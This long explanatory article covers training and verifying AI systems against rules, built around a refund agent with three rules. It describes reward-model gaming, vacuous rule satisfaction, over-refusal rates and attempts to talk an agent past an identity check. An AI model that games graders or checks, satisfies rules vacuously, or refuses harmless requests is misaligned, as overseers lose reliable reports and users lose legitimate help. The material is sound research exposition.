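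Gödel's minimum lacks shadow-lifting, so "red" got no signal. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their connectives. Neither DL2 nor Quantitative Linear Logic is idempotent. In DL2, writing the same requirement twice doubles its penalty. In Quantitative Linear Logic, "A and A" exceeds "A" by only $(\log 2)/p$, or 0.14 at $p=5$. At small $p$, however, this excess can give a positive value to a rule that holds.

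In tests on small image classifiers, a formal verifier could usually prove the rule for a larger share of cases after training with Quantitative Linear Logic than after training with its competitors. Flinkow and colleagues cannot fully explain why. Their results don't separate the effect of the unbounded scale from that of the smooth maximum, and they have no bound linking a low loss to a satisfied rule. They describe the experiments as demonstrations, too small to represent real applications.

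### What an exact probability costs

Semantic loss doesn't depend on how the rule is worded, but computing it requires adding up the probabilities of every combination of outputs that satisfies the rule. Three combinations satisfy R1, but a rule over 40 yes-or-no outputs can have up to $2^{40}$, about a trillion. For arbitrary formulas, computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that.

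Xu and colleagues make the sum manageable for many rules by compiling the formula once, before training, into a circuit in which every "and" becomes a multiplication and every "or" an addition. This gives the right probability only if the parts of each "and" share no variables and the parts of each "or" can never be true together, because probabilities multiply only for independent events and add only for exclusive ones. The usual way of writing R1 meets neither condition, but "only approve, or only decline, or only refer" meets both, so adding the probabilities of its three parts gives the correct 0.504.

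One pass up the circuit then computes the loss, and one pass down computes the gradient. Both take time proportional to the circuit's size, but for some formulas the circuit grows exponentially.

Compilation doesn't remove the assumption that the outputs are independent. Suppose a case could go either way, and the classifier gives "approve" and "decline" 0.5 each and "refer" 0. Independent draws produce exactly one decision only half the time, so the semantic loss is 0.69. The classifier can lower this loss only by becoming more certain, so the penalty biases it towards confident answers, whether or not the evidence justifies them.

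### From classifiers to language models

A language model can be unsure between "approve" and "decline" and still never write both. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so once the model has written "approve", the probability of "decline" can drop to almost zero. The same dependence makes it much harder to compute the probability that an output satisfies a rule. To find the probability that the twelfth token of a refusal is "careless", a program would have to compute the probability of every possible eleven-token sequence followed by "careless" and add up the results. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) note in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that for these models, computing the probability of even a rule about a single output is #P-hard.

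Their solution is to compute the probability only in the neighbourhood of one reply at a time. The model first writes a reply $y$. For each position $i$, the program swaps in every possible token, leaves the rest of the reply as it is, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the resulting texts. This gives the probability of each token at that position given all the others, both before and after it. The program then treats the positions as independent, so that the probability of a nearby reply $\tilde y$ is

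$$\tilde p_y(\tilde y)=\prod_i p(\tilde y_i\mid y_{-i})$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the reply without its $i$-th token. A compiled circuit can now add up the probabilities of all the nearby replies that obey the rule, and the negative logarithm of the total, averaged over sampled replies, is the pseudo-semantic loss. The procedure is expensive. A reply of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a million one-token variants, and the basic algorithm scores them all.

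Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on two puzzles and on toxic language. Adding the loss raised the share of correct solutions from 22.4% to 28.2% on sudokus with ten missing cells, and the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 79.0% on maps from the video game Warcraft. The gain on maps was small because the step-by-step model already did well without the rule. A network that predicted each edge of the path independently reached 61.2% with the original semantic loss.

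For toxic language, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a rule that no word from a list of slurs and swear words may appear. They gave the model many prompts, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted the prompts for which an automatic classifier found at least one continuation toxic:

| Version of GPT-2 | All prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.1% | 67.3% |
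| Original, with the listed words blocked as it writes | 27.9% | 57.9% |
| Further trained on its own non-toxic text | 14.1% | 35.7% |
| The same training plus pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| The same again, with the listed words blocked | 9.2% | 18.7% |

Blocking the listed words fully enforces the rule about the list, but it barely reduced toxicity, because a text can be toxic without them. Adding the loss term reduced toxicity more than the training data alone did, mostly on toxic prompts, so its effect seems to have spread beyond the listed words. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 25.9 to 28.1 with the loss term and slightly more without it.

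The shop might try the same approach for R3, using a list of words such as "careless" and "dishonest". The GPT-2 result gives some hope that the model would also learn to avoid related phrasing. But toxicity is a much broader target than R3, and "You should have read the terms" contains no word that belongs on the list.

A different way to use semantic loss with a language model is to apply it to the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. They ask the model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?", and read off the probability of "yes" each time. The rule "if it is a flower, it is mortal" fails only when the first answer is yes and the second is no. With probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the loss is therefore

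$$L=-\log\bigl(1-p_1(1-p_2)\bigr)$$

If $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.3$, the rule fails with probability 0.63 and the loss is 0.99. Training can reduce the loss by raising $p_2$, the model's probability that daffodils are mortal, or by lowering $p_1$, its probability that they are flowers. To prevent training from lowering $p_1$, Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact that daffodils are flowers to the rule. The new rule, "It is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal", holds only when both answers are yes, so the loss becomes $-\log(p_1p_2)$.

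The researchers trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested the resulting LoCo-LM on 85. Consistency is the share of rules a model obeys, counting only rules whose "if" part it believes. The original model scored 0.83, or 0.91 when an external logic solver corrected its answers, and the LoCo-LM scored 0.99. The F1 score for the facts rose from 0.81 to 0.96.

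Ordinary training on the same facts, without the rules, reached an F1 of only 0.03. About nine in ten facts in the data were false, and the model learned to answer "no" to nearly everything, which made it a weak baseline. When both methods instead used a random 10% of the full set of training facts, including some that the rules imply, ordinary training reached an F1 of 0.91 and the LoCo-LM reached 0.89. With 75%, both scored 0.98 for consistency. The rules therefore help most when examples are scarce, as Xu and colleagues found with MNIST.

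*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), the full version of the work, extends the method to negation and to rules read in reverse. Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds, so the logic adds little to training time.

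This method trains a model's answers to questions about a rule, so a refund agent could learn to say that an unchecked customer may not receive $620 and still call the refund function. To train R2 directly with semantic loss, the shop would need a variable for each event at each step, such as "large refund at step 5". Those events depend on one another, on what the customer writes and on what the tools return, so neither the independence assumption nor a calculation over the model's own tokens would fit them well.

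### Satisfying the rule without learning the concept

A network can reach a low rule loss in a way the developer did not intend, as in the daffodil example. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Takemura and Inoue measured one such case. They removed the labels from every 6 in a set of handwritten digits and gave the network the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. A network trained with semantic loss never broke the rule on the test images of 6s, but it recognised none of them. It had stopped classifying the upside-down images as 9s, so the rule's condition was never met and the rule held vacuously, as R2 does for an agent that never issues a large refund. Its overall accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without the rule. All the labelled images showed other digits and so taught the network not to answer "6", which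 probably made it easier to comply by avoiding "9" for the upside-down images than by answering "6" for the originals.

Another kind of shortcut arises when the rules treat two concepts alike. Suppose the shop trains an image classifier for identity documents using only the rule that every file contains one passport and one driving licence. A classifier that swaps the two labels satisfies this rule in every file, but it will fail once the shop adds a rule that applies only to passports.

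*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies when a set of rules allows such mistakes. In its opening example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits to outputs satisfy both rules, but only one is correct. The other seven are shortcuts, and they have the same rule loss as the correct assignment.

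If the rules still hold after two concepts are swapped, the rule set has a shortcut, but testing every pair this way can miss other shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but shifting every digit up by one, so that 2 becomes 0, breaks none.

Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A program can easily confirm a given shortcut by checking that the wrong assignment satisfies the rules, but no known method for showing that no shortcut exists is fast for every rule set. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. For small rule sets, a logic solver can still list all of them before training starts.

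To repair a rule set, their algorithm finds a shortcut, picks an output on which it differs from the intended assignment, and adds a rule that fixes this output to its correct value. It repeats this until no shortcuts are left, which takes at most as many rounds as there were shortcuts, and often far fewer. In the example with eight assignments, fixing the first output to 0 leaves two assignments, and fixing the second to 1 leaves only the intended one. A developer can also fix outputs with labelled examples, so two well-chosen labels would remove all the shortcuts in this example. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in a more general version of the problem, where each added rule may fix several outputs at once.

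Training can fail to find the right answer even when the rule set has no shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on images of the digits 0 to 4 with only four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still satisfy all four, because 3+2=5 and 3+3=6. Adding 0+2=2, 0+3=3 and 0+4=4 leaves only the correct reading. With all seven sums, the network trained with semantic loss reached only 27.1% accuracy, while Takemura and Inoue's own method reached 99.5%, up from 41.1% with four sums.

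Their method gives every possible reading of a pair of images its own entry in a matrix of rules, so a violation can be traced directly to the output responsible. On the task with the missing 6s, it recognised 92.3% of them. The researchers attribute the failures of semantic loss to partial degrees of truth, as in fuzzy logic, but this is doubtful because semantic loss computes an exact probability. NeurASP, an older system that also links each output to a single logical statement, did well on the sums but recognised none of the 6s. So how a system represents its rules can't be the whole explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested only digit images, and the ranking of methods may differ for a language model.

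The most practical of these repairs for the refund agent is to add labelled examples in which the "if" part of the rule is true. For R2, these would be cases where the customer passes the identity check and the agent then pays out more than $500. The task loss then penalises the agent for avoiding large refunds altogether, which the rule loss alone would never do.

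## Measuring whether a trained model obeys its rules

A constraint loss close to zero shows only that the model met the rule on its training inputs. To find out how the model behaves on other inputs, a developer can test random inputs and count violations, search for an input that causes a violation, or try to prove that no such input exists. Random testing gives the weakest evidence but works on any model, while proof gives the strongest but works only for a small range of models.

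### Random sampling

Suppose the shop runs its trained refund agent on 3,000 test cases and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

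A shop that finds no violations in 3,000 test cases can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. For any large test with no violations, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of cases, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the bound to 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, a shop with 100,000 cases a year would have 100 violations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million cases with no violations.

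For R2, only the large refunds count as trials. If 12 of the 3,000 cases are large refunds, the bound on their violation rate is 22%. Running the same 300 cases ten times doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials, since the repeats don't test any cases outside the 300.

The bound also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test cases. If customers discover a sentence that gets them past the identity check, they will use it far more often than it appeared in the test cases.

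### Searching for a violation

A gradient attack looks for the worst input instead of a typical one. It leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise the rule's penalty. It starts near a real input and repeats one step many times:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_B\bigl(x_k+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L_{\text{rule}}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is the region of inputs that the rule covers, and $\Pi_B$ moves any point outside $B$ to the nearest point inside it. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, even though the steps go up the gradient in this case.

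Random sampling and attacks can give very different results for the same network. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) tested digit classifiers on the rule that changing each pixel by at most 0.3 must change each output by at most 0.05. A network trained without the rule obeyed it on 85.64% of randomly altered images but on only 0.49% of attacked ones. Training with DL2 raised the rate on attacked images to 92.38% but lowered the network's accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%.

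Researchers trained a small network to steer a gliding drone, with the rule that it must pitch down when it is far above its planned path. Without rule training, the network obeyed in 96.88% of random samples but only 34.38% of attacked ones. Training with DL2 raised these figures to 100% and 98.44%, but nearly doubled the steering error.

An attack that fails to find a violation doesn't prove that the model obeys the rule. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the penalty, even if a violation exists elsewhere in the region. It can also stall where the penalty is flat, as DL2's penalty is wherever the rule holds.

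A customer's message can't be changed in small steps, so the shop can have people or other models write messages designed to persuade the agent to skip the identity check. This is called red-teaming. As with a gradient attack, failing to find an input that works doesn't prove that none exists.

### Proving that no violation exists

Formal verification covers every input in a stated region, including those that no test would try. For a network $f$, a real input $\hat x$ and a rule $P$, the verifier tries to establish that

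$$P(f(x))\ \text{ holds for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

which means that no single input value may differ from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. The verifier either proves the statement, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

A very small network shows how the proof works. It has one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, two internal units $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, and the output $y=h_1+h_2$. The rule is $y\le1.5$. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate gives $y\le2$, which is too loose to prove the rule. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. On the positive half $h_2$ is 0, and on the negative half $h_1$ is 0, so $y$ is at most 1 on both halves and the rule is proved.

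In a larger network, each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially. Modern verifiers compute tighter estimates to avoid most of the splits.

### The same networks under attack and under proof

Flinkow and colleagues compared Quantitative Linear Logic with DL2, four fuzzy logics and the connectives of Varnai and Dimarogonas. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and 340 photographs of dice. They trained each combination of rule and logic from five random starting points (seeds) and averaged the results. They attacked every test image, then ran the verifier Marabou on a random subset, with a limit of 30 seconds per case.

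The rule for Fashion-MNIST requires the true class of a clothing picture to score at least as high as every footwear class, and the true class of a footwear picture to score at least as high as every clothing class, even when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. The network may mistake a shirt for a coat, for example, but not for a sneaker. The rule for MNIST, called classification robustness, requires the correct digit to keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2.

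| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | No rule | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | Quantitative Linear Logic | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| MNIST robustness | No rule | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
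| | Quantitative Linear Logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks trained with DL2 appear to obey the clothing rule almost perfectly when tested with an attack. However, Marabou proved the rule for only 31.0% of cases, found a violation in 32.4%, and left 36.6% undecided. The attack had therefore missed violations in roughly a third of the cases.

The main reason is that each attack used the same logic as the training. When the researchers attacked the DL2 networks with a penalty from Quantitative Linear Logic instead, the rule held in only 61.8% of cases. For the Gödel networks on MNIST, the same change reduced the share from 94.7% to 0.3%. The networks trained with the four fuzzy logics all had a verified rate of 0% on this rule. An attack result therefore means little if the attack used the same penalty as the training.

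The paper's opening pages give Quantitative Linear Logic a verified rate of 97.4% on the clothing rule, while the table above gives 87.2%. The figures differ because they use different values of $p$, which sets how closely the logic follows the exact maximum and minimum. The researchers tried values of 1, 2, 5 and 10, which gave verified rates of 97.4%, 90.4%, 87.2% and 88.0%. The highest rate, at $p=1$, came with slightly lower accuracy, 84.4%. The table uses $p=5$, as does the researchers' main comparison across rules. All four verified rates are far higher than DL2's.

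Results varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. DL2's verified rate on MNIST was 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Across five seeds, that mean and spread are possible only if one seed had a rate of at least 46% and the other four were close to zero. A developer who trained once with DL2 would most likely have got a network with almost no provable cases.

One further rule, which requires only that the correct digit's score stay above a fixed threshold, helps to explain DL2's weakness. The rule contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differ only in that DL2's penalty stops at zero once the rule is satisfied. On MNIST, DL2 reached a verified rate of 24.2%, while Quantitative Linear Logic and Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic both reached 93.4%. Continuing to raise the score after the rule is satisfied therefore seems to make a large difference to the verified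 rate.

The dice rule is the closest to R1. Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces is visible in these photographs, so the network must predict exactly one of the two. Quantitative Linear Logic achieved a verified rate of only 14.7%, compared with 3.2% for DL2 and 6.2% without rule training. Its rate rose to 69.7% when the rule required only "not both". A network can satisfy "not both" by predicting fewer faces, which probably makes that rule easier to learn. The ranking of the logics on dice is uncertain because there were only 68 test images. On "not both", the best settings of Quantitative Linear Logic and of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic were almost level, at 82.9% and 82.4%.

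Flinkow and colleagues kept the networks very small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, so that verification would finish. Verification still took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training.

The choice of test can also affect which logic appears best. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) scored rules on ordinary test images, without attacking the model or trying to prove that it obeyed them. For an if-then rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best fuzzy variant scored 90.74% and DL2 scored 52.21%. The later results don't contradict this, because they concern different rules. But a developer who chose a fuzzy logic based on these figures would not have known that its verified rate on another rule could be zero.

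### Training, verifying and training again

A counterexample shows the developer where the model fails, so verification can guide the next round of training. The developer writes one formula, trains the model with it, verifies the trained model against it, and retrains if the proof fails. Flinkow and colleagues call this cycle continuous verification.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, followed a similar loop for models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a free face, such as a river bank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The first model, built with a method called XGBoost, adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. Each tree compares inputs with fixed thresholds and returns a constant, so the whole model divides the inputs into a finite number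 of regions with one value in each. A logic solver can check all the regions exactly. Kumar wrote four specifications:

- A: if groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict spreading.
- B: stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- C: if the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and shaking is below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- D: the same as C, but only for almost flat ground.

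The original model was 82.5% accurate and broke all four rules. The solver found each counterexample within a second. Kumar then retrained the model with monotone constraints, which allow the prediction to move in only one direction as a chosen input rises. Accuracy fell to 69.3%. The solver proved that the retrained model obeyed rule B but found new counterexamples to A, C and D.

Monotone constraints control the direction of an effect but not its size. In the new counterexample to A, groundwater was 5.014 metres deep, but the site was only 11 metres from a free face, which was enough to change the prediction to "spreading". Without the solver, a developer could easily have assumed that the constraints had worked. Ordinary testing would have been little help in checking C, because only four sites in the training data met its condition.

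Kumar next tried a different type of model, which adds up separate learned curves for each input and for some pairs of inputs, and put monotone constraints on all four inputs. The solver proved B, C and D. A still failed narrowly, because the model gave a 50.3% probability of spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres. Accuracy was 67.2%.

That accuracy is not much better than that of a model that always predicts "no spreading", which would be right for the 58% or so of sites that did not spread and would satisfy all four specifications. Three proofs out of four is also less impressive than it sounds, because any model that satisfies C also satisfies D.

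How a developer formulates a proof can matter as much as the solver's speed. Rule B compares the model's outputs for two inputs. Proving it directly for the XGBoost model took 480 seconds, but Kumar also proved it in 0.6 seconds by checking each tree separately. This works because a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases. If a tree fails the check, the model may still obey the rule, because the other trees can offset the decrease.

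### Better predictions and rule compliance

Some studies of rule training measure whether predictions improve rather than how often the model breaks a rule. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) used the first events in each business or hospital record to predict how the case would end. They expressed the known outcomes and the rules as fuzzy-logic formulas and trained a network to make all the formulas as true as possible.

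They trained in two stages. For the first five passes through the data, the known outcomes had a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2. Each rule then received the score

$$g_i=\bar s_i\,e^{-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(s_i)}$$

where $\bar s_i$ is how true the rule was on average across the validation cases and $\operatorname{Var}(s_i)$ is how much this varied. They dropped the rules with low scores and trained for 50 more passes with the rest.

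The largest gain was on records of sepsis patients, where only 4% of the training cases complied with the rules. Two-stage training reached an F1 score of 89.96%, compared with 73.26% for an LSTM (a standard network for sequences) trained without rules. Adding all the rules at once, with no weighting or pruning, scored 37.52% according to the results table. The paper's text gives 52.44% for this method, but the tables list that number for the LSTM on another dataset.

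However, the test set favoured the rules, because the researchers had enriched it with cases in which the rules held and agreed with the recorded outcome. These compliant cases made up 32.3% of it. On an ordinary test with later patients, the two-stage network scored 75.82% and the LSTM 70.59%, so careful rule training still improved prediction by about five points. Adding all the rules at once scored 18.79%, which the researchers attribute to the network satisfying rules vacuously. These F1 scores don't measure how often the trained network's outputs broke a rule, and the study doesn't report that.

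### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition for neural network verification tools gives a good picture of the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks in the problems set range from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but a tool may run out of time on any of them.

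The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One network with up to 68 million parameters has only five inputs, and another with up to 67 million has two. A verifier can cut the range of two inputs into many small pieces, but it can't do the same for the 150,528 pixel values of the largest network, an image classifier. But some properties tested on that classifier let only a single pixel change.

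Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two purpose-built image transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow. The properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large as the largest network in the competition and about a million times as large as the image transformers.

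Even a finished proof depends on the verifier being correct. In a competition for verification tools, the organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its results, so a case very close to the limit can pass in one software version and fail in another. Under the competition's 2026 rules, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property with zero tolerance when run in a fixed reference program.

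### What a proof can say about a language model

Language models are also hard to verify for reasons other than their size. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that existing verifiers assume a network that always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model samples its reply token by token. Text inputs also differ from images. A verifier for images covers a continuous region in which every point is a possible picture. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues note that the region around the numerical form of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence, in which case a proof about the region does not cover any other message a customer could send.

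BEAVER proves something narrower, namely limits on the probability that a model's reply to one given prompt obeys a rule. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of a complete reply $s$, the quantity of interest is

$$P=\sum_{s\ \text{obeys the rule}}\mu(s)$$

Nobody can list every possible reply, so the program builds a tree of partial replies. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved one. If that reply is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, a checker decides whether it obeys the rule. Throughout, $P$, the probability that a reply obeys the rule, is at least the total probability of the replies that have passed and at most 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

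Suppose the shop applies this to a prompt that calls for a refusal, with a checker for R3. After some time, the program has found passing replies with a total probability of 0.70 and failing replies with a total of 0.04, leaving 0.26 unresolved. The probability that the refusal obeys R3 is then between 0.70 and 0.96. If the shop requires 99%, it already knows that the prompt fails. Proving that a prompt meets the requirement would take much longer, because the program would have to find passing replies with a total probability of at least 0.99. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so such a proof is realistic mainly for short or highly predictable answers.

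Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling method did with the same amount of computation. These proofs rely on the checker's verdicts. The checker can be a grading model, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same reply. If it misjudges what counts as an insult, the limits on $P$ will reflect that mistake.

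To cover more than one prompt, the researchers drew prompts at random from a set of hostile instructions and calculated a confidence interval. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these instructions made the model risky. The limits for each prompt are proved, but the claim about all prompts is statistical and holds only for the distribution the prompts came from, as with the shop's 3,000 test cases.

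Proving that the trained agent obeys R2 is even less feasible. BEAVER's checker checks a single reply, whereas R2 concerns a sequence of tool calls that also depends on what the customer writes and what the shop's database returns. A proof would have to cover all of these possibilities. The monitor for R2, by contrast, has only two states, so a developer can check every transition by hand.

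## Rewarding rule-following with reinforcement learning

A constraint loss cannot teach R3, the rule against refusals that pass judgement on the customer, because no formula over the model's output probabilities expresses it. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, which can come from a program, a person or another model. For R3, a grading model can score each finished refusal.

### Rule Based Rewards

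One of OpenAI's rules for its chatbots, that a refusal should not be judgemental towards the user, is almost the same as R3. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a grading model and a small amount of human labelling to train models to follow such rules. OpenAI has used the method since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

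The researchers split the written policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". They had observed that language models are more accurate at answering narrow questions like these than at rating a reply against a long policy. A set of rules then ranks replies by which propositions are true of them. If the model should refuse a request, the best reply apologises and refuses without judging. A judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a reply with forbidden content ranks last.

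A grading model reads the request and the reply and answers "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest of four grading models matched these labels 93.6% of the time, while the next largest matched them only 74.8% of the time.

The reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ adds these numbers, each with its own weight, to a score for helpfulness:

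$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{help}}(p,c)+\sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people would rate as more helpful. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known rank to each prompt. For every pair in which $c_a$ ranks above $c_b$, they minimised the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

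which is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of reply, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### A reward for R3

Suppose the shop uses three propositions for refusals: the reply judges the customer, it states the refusal clearly, and it gives the reason. Reply A is "We can't refund this order because the return period ended on 3 March." Reply B is the same, but adds "You should have read the terms before buying." The weights and scores below are invented.

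| | Helpfulness | Judges the customer | States the refusal | Gives the reason | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Reply A | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2.60 |
| Reply B | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

On helpfulness alone, B would score higher, perhaps because it is longer. The judgement penalty takes 2.7 points off B's score and only 0.06 off A's, so training makes A more probable. For A to lead by one point, as the fitting requires, the penalty's weight must be about −1.6 or lower. At −0.4, B would still score higher, and the agent would learn to lecture customers.

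Reply C insults the customer less openly, saying that the return period ended on 3 March, "as anyone who reads the terms will know". If the grader assigns only a 0.12 probability that C judges the customer, and C's other scores match B's, C's total is 2.70. That is higher than A's total, so training would favour a refusal that breaks R3 in a way the grader tends to miss.

### Safety, over-refusal and tone

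Mu and colleagues compared three large models. They trained one on helpfulness data alone. For the second they added replies that experienced annotators had rated against the safety policy, and for the third they used rule-based rewards. Researchers who didn't know which model had written which reply then judged the results:

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | F1 of the two |
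|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of those refusals but gave a few unsafe replies. It has the higher F1 score because F1 weights both kinds of error equally, so a developer who cared mainly about safety could reasonably choose human ratings instead.

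Tone is closer to R3, and human ratings did better on it. In tests on medium-sized models, 93.8% of refusals were in the ideal style with the full set of human ratings, 76.7% with rule-based rewards, and 0% with helpfulness data alone. When the researchers cut the human data to 518 replies, the number they had labelled to tune the grader, the share fell to 1.2%. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

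A weakness of these style figures is that they come from the same propositions that supplied the reward, and the blind human evaluation covered only safety and over-refusal. A refusal like reply C could therefore have counted as ideal.

### Teaching the model the text of the rules

With Rule Based Rewards, the rules stay in the grader's instructions, and the model has to infer them from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the model the rules directly. The method relies on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

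OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each training request, the developers put the relevant part of the safety policy into the prompt and had the model reason about it and answer. They then deleted the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the remaining text, so that it learned to recall the policy without having it in the prompt. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the policy scored the answers.

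In OpenAI's published example, a user writes in a letter-substitution code to ask how to take payments for a website without the police tracing him. The model decodes the message, works through the policy in its chain of thought and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 was also a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the rules.

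Other developers have since applied the idea to open models. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight safety categories and used them to produce about 1,000 training examples with full reasoning. Training on these examples improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by about 1%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained weaker models on the reasoning of stronger ones, and traced unsafe behaviour in the resulting models to the weaker models' original training.

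This method would make the text of R3 available to the refund agent in every case, including kinds of refusal that never came up in training. But the agent would learn the rules as they stood during training. If the shop later lowered the limit in R2 to $300, the agent might still recall $500 and reason correctly from the outdated limit.

### Rewards from programs and rubrics

When a program can test whether a response follows a rule, it can supply the reward without a grading model. Researchers study this mostly with constraints on wording and format, such as "use at most 20 sentences". The standard test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 many models scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models had mostly learned those 25 types. They built IFBench, a test with 58 new types, and leading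 models of the time scored below 50% on it.

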